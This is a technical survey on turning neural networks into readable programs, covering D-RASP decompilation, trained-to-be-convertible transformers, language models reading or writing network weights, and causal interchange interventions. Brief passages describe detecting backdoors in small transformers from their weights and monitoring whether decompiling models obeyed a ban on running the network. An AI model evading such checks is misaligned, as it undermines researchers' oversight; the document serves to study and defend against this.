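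Each of the four terms becomes a Select line with its own matrix. The rows and columns of EᵀWE correspond to tokens, so a person can read off which tokens attend to which. For example, if the matrix has large values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each token attends to copies of itself. The head's output splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which become two new variables. Later layers repeat the procedure with all existing variables.

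Layer normalisation interferes with this. Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, a standard transformer subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor with negligible effect. They prove that if the replacement has no effect at all, some D-RASP program has the same input-output map as the network, and one can write it down directly from the weights.

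The theorem gives functional equivalence on every input the network accepts. The equivalence is also structural, because a linear formula recovers the residual stream at each layer from the program's variables. This is the closest a trained network comes to having a source program. But the program is the network in another notation, with each MLP copied unchanged, so it explains little by itself.

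The translated program can also be very long. A network with one layer and one head translates to 13 lines. With four heads per layer, and each MLP split into a separate function for each input variable, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head in the fourth layer has 2,000 variables available and needs a Select for every ordered pair of them, or 4 million Selects. The four heads in that layer therefore account for 16 million of the 16,201,616 lines in the translation of a four-layer network.

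### Pruning and simplifying

The second step looks for a small part of this program that is enough to reproduce the network's predictions. Each connection gets a gate that can close during training. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant vector, the same for all inputs and positions, so the receiving component learns nothing about the input from it. Training adjusts the gates and the constants together to minimise

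D(network, pruned network) + λ · (expected number of open connections),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger λ gives a shorter program and usually a worse match. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

They never write out all 16 million lines. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, where each connection stands for many lines. Then they prune individual paths through the network, and finally single Selects.

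The method next tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library. A Select matrix might become "k == q", which attends to copies of the current token, and an MLP might become an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. Library operations replaced 34% of the Selects, 30% of the Projects and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs. The method makes the other matrices sparser and moves their entries closer to whole numbers. A person interprets the other MLPs from examples of their inputs and outputs.

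The network that finds the most frequent letter in a string shows how much can go. Huang and colleagues trained one version with a single layer and one with four layers, whose translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduces both to the same three lines, here without the special treatment of markers:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
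```

The empty selector gives every position equal weight, so `a1` contains the relative frequency of each letter. The second line uses these frequencies as scores, so the most frequent letter gets the highest score.

Line counts make some programs look simpler than they are, because a line can contain a large matrix. The five-line sorting program has a Select matrix with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers, so the matrix has more than 22,000 entries. It does most of the sorting by favouring numbers slightly larger than the current one.

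Pruning gives evidence about structure as well as function, because each cut is an intervention on the network and the surviving connections were already there. But the method evaluates each change by its effect on the output, without checking that the remaining variables keep their original values. When it splits an MLP, it also replaces the original function with newly trained ones. So a proof guarantees the program's structure after the first step, but after the second, the evidence for that structure depends on how the experimenters arrived at the program. A later section covers the more general limits of interventions.

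### Which networks have short programs

Earlier work had suggested that transformers generalise to inputs longer than those in training (length generalisation) on tasks that have a short RASP program. If so, networks that generalise might contain such programs. To test this conjecture, Huang and colleagues trained small networks with up to four layers on inputs of at most 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and kept the network that generalised best for each task.

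| | Generalise to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Do not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting and several kinds of copying. The three failures are copying strings with repeated patterns, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even). The parity and addition networks hadn't fully learned their tasks even at the training lengths, where their accuracy was 93.9% and 50.0%, so they are weak examples of networks that solve a task without a short program. Better examples are a counting network and a copying network that scored 100% at the training lengths and 0% on the longest inputs, and that could not be decompiled.

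In the formal-language tasks, the network has to list the symbols that may come next at each point in a string. The five networks that generalised but could not be decompiled all failed when a constant replaced the divisor in layer normalisation. One of them had learned strings of correctly nested brackets up to three deep. Networks for depths of two, four and twelve could all be decompiled, so the depth-three task very likely has a short program too. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a program because it assumes that a constant can replace the divisor. A failed decompilation is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

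They also trained ten networks with different random seeds on each algorithmic task, and here decompilation success tracked generalisation less closely than in the table above. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. In their lay summary, Huang and colleagues claim only that "some Transformers" implement simple RASP programs, which fits these results.

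### What 90% agreement leaves open

Like whole-program accuracy, match accuracy allows no differing tokens, so it is stricter for tasks with long answers. With 50-token answers, independent differences on 0.2% of tokens reduce match accuracy to about 90%. When the task is to find the most frequent letter, the answer is a single token, so 90% match accuracy allows one wrong answer in ten.

Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% limit by common sense. The limit applies to the pruned program. The later replacement of matrices has its own limits, set relative to the accuracy at that point, so two of the published programs end up below 90%. One for the interleaved majority task falls from 92% to 80%, and one for counting from 94% to 86%. For both tasks, a different network produced a program that stayed above 90%, and the average over all decompiled networks is 95%.

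A single match percentage for all lengths up to 150 doesn't show whether the mismatches are scattered at random or all come from one kind of input. Two programs that each match the network on 90% of inputs may disagree with each other on as many as 20%.

Even with a higher limit, a program could match the network without working the same way. When a network is nearly always right, any correct program for the task will nearly always match it. The decompiled sorting network gets 97.8% of lists right at the training lengths and 100.0% on longer ones. A textbook sorting routine would therefore match it on about 98% of inputs or more, while the extracted program matches it on only 90%. The reason to prefer the extracted program is that it came from the network's weights, which match accuracy doesn't measure.

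Agreement on the network's mistakes would be more informative than agreement on its correct answers, because a program that gives the same wrong answers is much less likely to be just another solution to the task. Huang and colleagues could report match accuracy separately for inputs that the network gets wrong, although their best networks make so few mistakes that this would require a large sample.

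### Inputs longer than those in training

Match accuracy, like any test of equivalence, depends on the inputs tested. Huang and colleagues measure it on inputs of all lengths up to 150, three times the training maximum. They argue that a program matching the network only at the training lengths can't help explain why the network fails on longer inputs.

One test used six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. When these networks were pruned and tested only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three could be decompiled. The other three still had a match accuracy of nearly zero once their layer normalisation was linear.

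For half of these networks, whether a short program exists depends on whether the domain includes long inputs. Training did not determine how the networks should behave on those inputs, and Huang and colleagues considered that the pruned program might be failing to copy messy behaviour there. Someone who only cares about inputs of up to 50 tokens could reasonably call these three networks decompilable.

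The longer inputs also make the test harder to pass by accident. If a network copies perfectly up to 50 tokens but fails at 100, a correct copying program would match it on the shorter inputs but not on the longer ones. Longer inputs don't help in this way for networks that generalise, because a correct program matches them at every length.

### Different programs for one task

Different programs for the same task conflict only if they describe the same network. Two networks can solve a task in different ways, and then both programs may be right. The experiment with ten seeds per task compares separate networks:

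| Task | Decompiled, out of 10 | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 9 | 5 | 4 |

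The pruned graph records which heads and MLPs remain connected. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter have seven different graphs but give the same program, because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs an operation. Networks with the same graph can contain different matrices. For copying backwards, the average correlation between corresponding matrices was 0.67, compared with 0.96 for sorting.

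Huang and colleagues also pruned each network several times with different values of λ, which tests whether one network can give several programs. For 10 of the 21 networks, every run with a match above 90% led to the same program. For the other 11, more than one program met that standard. Most of these differences are mild. In 17 of the 21 networks, the pruned graph from every successful run either contained the published graph or was part of it, so the programs describe the same connections in more or less detail. In the other four, at least one run kept some connections that the published program lacks and dropped others that it has. These four are the clearest cases of competing programs for one network, and match accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

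One pair of programs comes from two checkpoints (saved versions) of a single training run. The task is to copy a string in which tokens may repeat but no pair of adjacent tokens appears twice. Suppose the string is 3 5 3 7 and the network has written 3 5 3. The last token alone doesn't determine the next one, because 3 is followed by 5 in one place and by 7 in another, so the network needs the last two tokens.

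The program from the earlier checkpoint, saved at step 3,300, uses two separate Selects. One favours positions whose previous token is 3, and the other favours positions where the token before that is 5. The program adds the two scores:

| Token in the string | Previous token is 3 | Token before that is 5 | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 5 | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
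| 7 | yes | yes | 2 |

The 7 gets the highest score, and the program copies it. In the program from the final network, an MLP first combines each token with the two before it into a single variable, which has a separate value for each of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible triples of ordinary tokens. One Select then finds the triple that begins with 5 3, and the program outputs that triple's last token.

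Huang and colleagues conclude that the network's mechanism kept changing after its performance had levelled off. Their strongest evidence is that they could split the earlier network's MLP into functions of one variable, but when they tried the same with the final network, its match accuracy fell below 90%. This evidence is weaker if accuracy fell only slightly below 90%, to 89% for example, because the result would then exaggerate the difference between the two networks.

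Match accuracy can't show which checkpoint a program came from. The program extracted from the earlier checkpoint copies 99% of strings correctly, and the final network copies at least 99.7% correctly in every length range. The two agree whenever both are right, so the earlier program should match the final network on roughly 98% of inputs. The program extracted from the final network matches it on only 91%, so by this measure the earlier program would be the better description of the final network.

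### Networks trained to be convertible

Another approach is to restrict the network before training so that it converts directly into a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, divide the residual stream into named variables, as Tracr does. Most heads read one variable each for the query, key and value and attend to exactly one position, while a second kind of head counts matches. Each MLP is a lookup table with a few inputs. During training, the network holds a gradually sharpening probability distribution over these discrete choices. Taking the most likely option for each choice then gives a discrete network, which a fixed procedure converts into a functionally identical Python program.

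In this design, the program and the network can't diverge, but accuracy may fall when the choices become discrete. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) extracted a program from an addition network partway through training, when the network answered 90.50% of problems completely correctly. That program got 14.16% right, while the one extracted at the end of training got 56.12%.

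An exact conversion doesn't guarantee a correct program or a readable one. One of Lee and colleagues' histogram programs scored 100% on sampled tests but output 6 for an input of seven 4s. It counted the 4s correctly, but 7 was missing from its possible outputs because it was never the answer in a training example. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained, five networks were correct on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven values. Their programs for ranking values by frequency are more than 2,000 lines of Python long, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but not the whole algorithm.

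*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) modifies the architecture and the training to improve performance. When Lee and colleagues tested their own implementation of these changes on frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 64.98%, though results on one task are weak evidence about the method in general.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) try to extract shorter programs than a direct conversion gives. In their Discrete Transformer, heads copy single numbers from other positions, and small MLPs usually combine two numbers at a time. After training, they test whether each head follows a simple rule, such as looking back a fixed number of positions or picking the largest recent value. For each MLP, they search for a formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. Unlike a direct conversion, this doesn't guarantee an exact match, because a formula can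 fit all the recorded values and still differ elsewhere. For example, abs(x) and "x if x > 0 else 0" agree on counts but not on negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the constraints on the architecture can lead to different but equivalent programs for the same task. These programs can all be correct because they come from separately trained networks.

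## Programs that language models write from a network's weights

General-purpose language models can also act as decompilers, without any special training on programs and weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two of them the weights of a small game-playing network and asked for an equivalent Python program. Both models wrote programs that passed every behavioural test the researchers ran. However, the network was unusual because a language model had written its weights directly.

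In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads or writes a network's weights itself, without gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in a blog post on 2 November 2026. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute started checking the claims the next day and published a preliminary note after a three-day sprint. Most of their results come from one to five runs. The models they studied wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody has independently reviewed it.

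### Decompiling a Breakout network

The game is a miniature version of Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of a 10 × 10 board bounces a ball upwards to break bricks. The network receives six grids of this size, has two hidden layers of 32 units, and chooses among six actions. Counting one bias per unit, it has

601 × 32 + 33 × 32 + 33 × 6 = 20,486 weights.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all of them in a single reply, from the game's rules and source code, without running anything. The reply also included design notes.

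Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then separately decompiled the network. Each received the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network or any of its layers, and not to simulate the game. Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

The ban on running the network matters because a model could otherwise fit a program to the network's behaviour without working anything out from the weights. Goworek and colleagues did not enforce the ban, although another agent later checked the runs and found no violation. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark from the same month, has stricter controls. It traces the arithmetic a model performs on the weights and flags any sequence of operations that amounts to running the network.

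Both Python programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. If those states were a random sample, the disagreement rate would be below about 0.006% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule for sampled tests. Over 1,000 games, both programs averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. Each move can break at most one brick, for one point, so these games contain more than half a million moves, and a different choice at almost any of them could have changed the average.

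The two models also decompiled three weaker Breakout networks, written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The resulting programs matched their networks in every tested state too, including the mistakes, so the decompilers did not simply write good Breakout programs of their own.

A Python program can easily match the network perfectly by repeating its multiplications. The decompiled programs are interesting because they express the network as rules, and the number of matching states doesn't measure that.

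### The writer's design notes

Both decompilers described the network the same way. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither decompiler found any connection to the bricks, so the network ignores them. Their description matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights.

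Astra's notes concern the intermediate quantities, so they help to rule out programs that a comparison of actions could not. For example, a program that moves an imaginary ball step by step to the bottom row would move the paddle exactly as the network does, although its series of ball positions appears nowhere in the network.

Still, the notes are weaker evidence than a compiled network's source program, because a language model, unlike Tracr, can describe a sensible plan and then make a mistake in the weights. An independent reading that agrees with the notes makes such a mistake less likely, but these readings were only partly independent. Astra was the writer and also one of the readers, and both readers knew the rules of the game, where predicting the landing point is an obvious strategy.

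Goworek and colleagues also gave both models the network without any information about the game, and this run is therefore stronger evidence than the agreement itself. Both models still wrote programs that reproduce the network's outputs on every board, and they determined that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid. Opus 5.5 also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

Interventions can test a writer's description more directly. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write networks for 20 unpublished games. In five of the strong networks, Lehmann recorded the expected effects of disabling components that the writers had named, then disabled them. Of 17 predictions, 14 were correct. In one network, the writer had labelled some channels as a flood fill, a procedure that spreads outwards from a starting cell through all connected cells. Setting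 these channels to zero reduced the success rate on new levels from 97% to 0%.

This result shows that the network needs those channels, but channels with a different function could be just as necessary. The three wrong predictions are a reason not to treat a writer's description as a source program.

### Boards that cannot occur

The decompiled programs for Astra's network match it even on boards that the game can never produce, but the exact translation of Opus 5.5's network into rules works only on boards that the game can produce. Goworek and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the weights. Astra's decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, while those of Opus 5.5 have weights of ±3.

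For example, suppose a unit detects whether a ball is in some region of the board and outputs tanh(w(s − 0.5)), where s is the number of balls in the region and w is the weight. The tanh function is smooth and levels off at −1 and 1.

| Balls in the region | Output with w = 3 | Output with w = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.905 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9998 | 1 |

The rule "1 if there is a ball in the region, otherwise −1" describes the unit on every board when the weight is large. When the weight is small, a similar rule with the values 0.905 and −0.905 is exact only if there is at most one ball, because a second ball produces a third value. The next layer may turn that small difference into a different action.

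A rule-based program for Opus 5.5's network can therefore be functionally equivalent to it on one domain but not on a larger one. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict how the network plays, since the game never has two balls. But the yes-or-no rule omits part of the mechanism, because the unit computes a smooth function that takes only two values during play. A program that used the smooth function would match the network on all boards but would be harder to read.

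### From written networks to trained ones

The written networks look very different from a network that learned the game through PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm).

| | Written by Astra | Written by Opus 5.5 | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
| Median size | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

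Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer have any effect. A decompiler therefore has far fewer weights and units to interpret than it would in a trained network of the same size.

The networks probably also contained a program to find, because Goworek and colleagues think that the language models first devise a strategy as rules and then translate it into weights. Earlier models could already devise the rules. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scores 580 at Breakout, but the network it wrote scored only 31. No short set of rules works well for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra's networks recognised about 50% of the images. Comparing each image with the average image of every digit gets 82%.

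Lehmann reaches a similar conclusion from the networks that the four strongest writers designed themselves. In these networks, 93% of the weights are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form". Decompiling such a network is more like decompiling a network compiled by Tracr than explaining a trained network.

On trained networks, Astra's readings were weaker. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiments and asked Astra three times about each, without tools and without the rules:

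- **Whac-A-Mole.** Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. But the player hits a mole by choosing "no-op", the action that normally does nothing, and Astra took this for an action the player avoids.
- **An asteroid that falls towards a moving spaceship.** Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row. It never noticed that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.
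- **A shooter that stays on the middle row.** In one run, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots, with 64% confidence. In the other two, it thought the player catches the targets.

Astra read the layouts from the weights. A Whac-A-Mole network with much less training used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But a person can also see the layout by plotting the sizes of the first layer's weights as a heatmap. An input that is never active during training keeps its small initial weights, so the heatmap shows where each kind of object appeared. A program also has to choose an action for every board, and Astra mostly missed what the actions do.

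The comparison with the Breakout experiment is uneven. The Breakout decompilers had the rules, the source code and Python, and had to write a program, whereas for the new games Astra had only the weights and the general input format, and had to describe the game. In a fairer test, the model would have the same help as the Breakout decompilers and would write a Python program from a trained network.

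Liu and Yang (2026) come closer to that test in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks with up to 38,401 weights to predict deaths in simulated patients, and planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value exceeds a threshold. Astra had to write a formula that reproduces the network's predictions. When it had a tool for calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs. On these networks and on others without a planted relationship, its formulas accounted for 88% to 98% of the variation in the predictions.

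In 18 of the runs, the tool let Astra query the network's predictions but not see the weights, and the formulas were just as good. A close match is therefore no evidence that a model has read the weights, unless the experimenter prevents it from running the network. The formulas also don't describe the networks' tanh units. Instead, the formulas add up straight lines, lines with a bend and products of inputs. The planted relationships were simple enough for such formulas to express well, which may not be true of the relationships a network learns from real patients' data.

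### Programs, predicted outputs and labels

Several other papers from 2026 report that language models can read weights, but they measure success differently. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the weights of small transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. They first tested whether the system could predict a new transformer's output from that transformer's weights and an input, and it did so with 99% accuracy.

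The language model carries out only the multiplications by the weights, in five steps, and ordinary code does the rest. When the language model had to simulate a whole MLP in one step, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. Kabra and colleagues found that a predictor that ignores the MLP's weights scores 45.1%, because the MLP's input is added unchanged to its output.

A system that predicted every output correctly would be functionally equivalent to the network, but it would itself be a larger network and would not produce a program that a person could read.

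In a second phase, Kabra and colleagues score short answers to fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons (units that never become active). They combine the answers into a suspicion score for backdoors. A network with a backdoor gets a higher score than a clean one about 93% of the time for one type of attack and 81% for a mixture of four types, compared with 50% for guessing. The 81% fell to 73% when they started this training from the model that had learned to predict outputs, so learning to simulate a network evidently did not make the model better at diagnosing one.

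In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) scores the labels that a language model gives to a network. Opus 5.5 received the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and had to name the dataset or the classes without tools. A correct label may come from memory rather than from the weights, so Ahmed tested this on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photos in ten classes. Its four vehicle classes normally have the outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 still recognized that these four outputs belong together, but it named the classes in their usual order and misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes it described. In this single run, it grouped the classes using the weights but named them from memory.

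In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) found a similar tendency when Opus 5.5 had to identify the training language of three small text models. Opus 5.5 answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one of the models had been trained on English. The reading tasks in *WeightBench* also require answers of this kind, such as the environment in which a network was trained. The best model scores 0.93 out of 1 on these tasks, but they don't require a program that reproduces what the network does.

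## What a matching program shows about a network's internal mechanism

A program that is functionally equivalent to a network predicts its output on every input in the domain. Even for a function with only four inputs, functional equivalence alone doesn't show which intermediate quantities the network computes, how editing its weights would affect it, or how it will behave on inputs outside the domain.

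### Two programs for one function

The function XOR ("exclusive or") returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. These two programs both compute it:

```
either = x or y                 only_x = x and not y
both   = x and y                only_y = y and not x
result = either and not both    result = only_x or only_y
```

| x, y | either | both | only_x | only_y | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
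| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network carries out the program on the left, with one unit for `either` and one for `both`. An experimenter runs it on (1, 1), but sets the `both` unit to 0, its value on (0, 0). The `either` unit still holds 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1.

The program on the right can't predict this. Its variables `only_x` and `only_y` are both 0 on (1, 1) and on (0, 0), so replacing one or both of them leaves the output at 0.

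Editing the weights shows the same difference. Permanently disabling the `both` unit makes the network compute "x or y" instead of XOR. Removing any one step of the right-hand program does not have this effect. Without `only_x`, for example, the program returns 1 only on (0, 1).

The programs can also give different outputs outside the domain. A network's inputs are real numbers, so it accepts 0.5 as well as 0 and 1. Suppose that "and" multiplies two values, "not" subtracts a value from 1, and "or" computes p + q − pq. The two programs still agree on the four original inputs. But when x and y are both 0.5, the left-hand program returns 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which rounds to 1, and the right-hand one returns 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375, which rounds to 0.

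### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The experimenter runs the program or network on b, replaces an intermediate value, such as that of `both`, with the value it takes on s, and continues the run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory from such interventions, in which an algorithm describes a network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

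To compare a program P with a network N, the experimenter first matches each variable V of the program with a site S in the network, such as a unit or a group of units. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions that lead to the same output in both:

IIA = (1/|D|²) · Σ [N(b; S ← S(s)) = P(b; V ← V(s))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs b and s in the domain D, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. With several variables, the experimenter can average their scores. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so a perfect score also implies functional equivalence.

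For XOR there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, so there are 32 interventions. The left-hand program scores 100% on the network that implements it. If the experimenter matches `only_x` with the `either` unit and `only_y` with the `both` unit, the right-hand program agrees with the network on 20 of the 32 interventions, or 62.5%. Swapping the two units gives the same score. No other matching within this pair of units could reach 100%, because each unit has the same value on (0, 1) and (1, 0), while `only_x` differs between those inputs.

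*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example. The network answers all four possible inputs correctly, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is only 81.25%, because its output differs from the program's in 6 of 32 interventions.

Trained networks often spread a variable over many units. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore rotates a layer's coordinates, swaps values in the new coordinates, and rotates back. It finds the rotation by gradient descent, to maximize agreement between the network's outputs and the program's.

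The score depends on the chosen interventions, and the theory doesn't specify which ones to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Even the small histogram network with 1,364 inputs has about 1.86 million input pairs for each variable. Experimenters usually evaluate a sample, and *PLOT* (2026) accordingly defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over the evaluated pairs.

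### Two ways to add on a circle

Trained networks compute the same function in different ways. The best-known case is modular addition, which adds two numbers a and b and wraps around at n, as hours do on a clock. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 when n = 12.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, review the earlier findings. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers trained on this task place every number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n and the whole number k is the frequency. The network adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplying their coordinates. Each possible answer c then gets the score

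cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest for the correct answer. The networks used three to eight frequencies and added up the scores. Nanda and colleagues supported this account by removing parts of the network and measuring the effect. The method later became known as the Clock.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that do something else with the same circle. They average the two points instead of adding the angles. The average lies inside the circle, at the angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The MLP then doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for an answer c as

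|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The following scores are for n = 12 and a single frequency, k = 1:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score for it | Pizza score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, and every answer scores 0. No two points are exactly opposite when n is odd, and most earlier work used a prime n. Using several frequencies also helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency may be close together at another.

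A Clock network and a Pizza network that both add correctly are functionally equivalent if only their answers are compared. Comparing the scores they assign to each possible answer would distinguish them without any intervention on the networks. This is an easy improvement on match accuracy, but it doesn't show that a program uses the same mechanism as the network, because a program could evaluate the Pizza formula directly without averaging two points.

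The method a network learns depends on its architecture and training. A network whose attention is fixed to be uniform tends to learn the Pizza, which needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. The Clock needs multiplication, which Nanda and colleagues attributed to attention. McCracken and colleagues mention that both methods can occur in the same network.

In one step of the Pizza, the MLP doubles the angle. *The Clock and the Pizza* establishes this by listing the MLP's outputs for all possible inputs, but doesn't explain how the MLP does it. So an explanation of a mechanism can include a component that researchers have checked only by its behaviour. *Modular addition without black-boxes* examines how the MLP computes its result.

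### Shuffles, and the case for a single algorithm

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining elements in which every element can be undone. The ways of shuffling a list form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Researchers have proposed two accounts of how networks learn to combine shuffles:

- **Matrices.** Chughtai and colleagues suggested that networks turn each element into a matrix and multiply the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so this account generalises the Clock.
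- **Cosets.** Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which are certain regular subsets of a group.

One example of a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the first card to the second place. If a second shuffle then moves whatever is in the second place to the third, the combined shuffle moves the first card to the third. A few such facts are enough to identify the combined shuffle without any matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, this finding refuted the claim that networks solve all group tasks by multiplying matrices.

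McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits have more in common than these disputes suggest. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number from 0 to 90 can be recovered from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainder after division by 7 is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder after division by 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the two cosets intersect only at 10, so the number is 10.

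A neuron that responds to a single frequency does something similar. If n = 66 and the frequency is 11, its response to a number depends only on the remainder after division by 6. If n = 67, this is only nearly true, because moving from 0 to 6 turns the angle by 66/67 of a full circle and so hardly changes the response. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with nearby angles an approximate coset. They prove that first-layer neurons of this kind are active only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. The network finds the answer by combining several of these sets.

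They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. Their bound guarantees, with probability ρ, that m random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than δm over all others if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 95% and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, and nine are enough if n is a hundred times larger. In experiments on Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary MLPs, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. After a change of variables that gives all neurons the same frequency, neurons from the three kinds of network looked alike.

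Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two implementations of the same search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue. At that level, they have a good case for modular addition. Their theory is only a conjecture for shuffles, although it fits the coset circuits. But the higher-level description doesn't predict whether 1 + 7 will get a lower score than 4 + 4, which can be measured. Anyone editing the step between attention and the MLP would also still need to know whether the network has already added the angles or only averaged the points.

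### Many explanations for one small network

Interchange interventions can rule out a wrong program, as in the XOR example, but several programs may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They then used two methods to search it, as exhaustively as they could, for explanations that pass the usual tests.

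The first search covered every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. 85 of these circuits still computed XOR perfectly when run without the rest of the network. For each of the 85, the search found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret the units as logic gates, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The other search started from the programs. It tested, by hand, two of the 56 formulas for XOR up to the depth considered against all groups of units. It found 159 ways to match a formula with the network at an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

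Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so these numbers do not mean that the network has tens of thousands of different algorithms. More importantly, two different formulas passed with a perfect score. Each correctly predicts the effect of swapping values at its own sites, so the interventions give no reason to prefer one of them.

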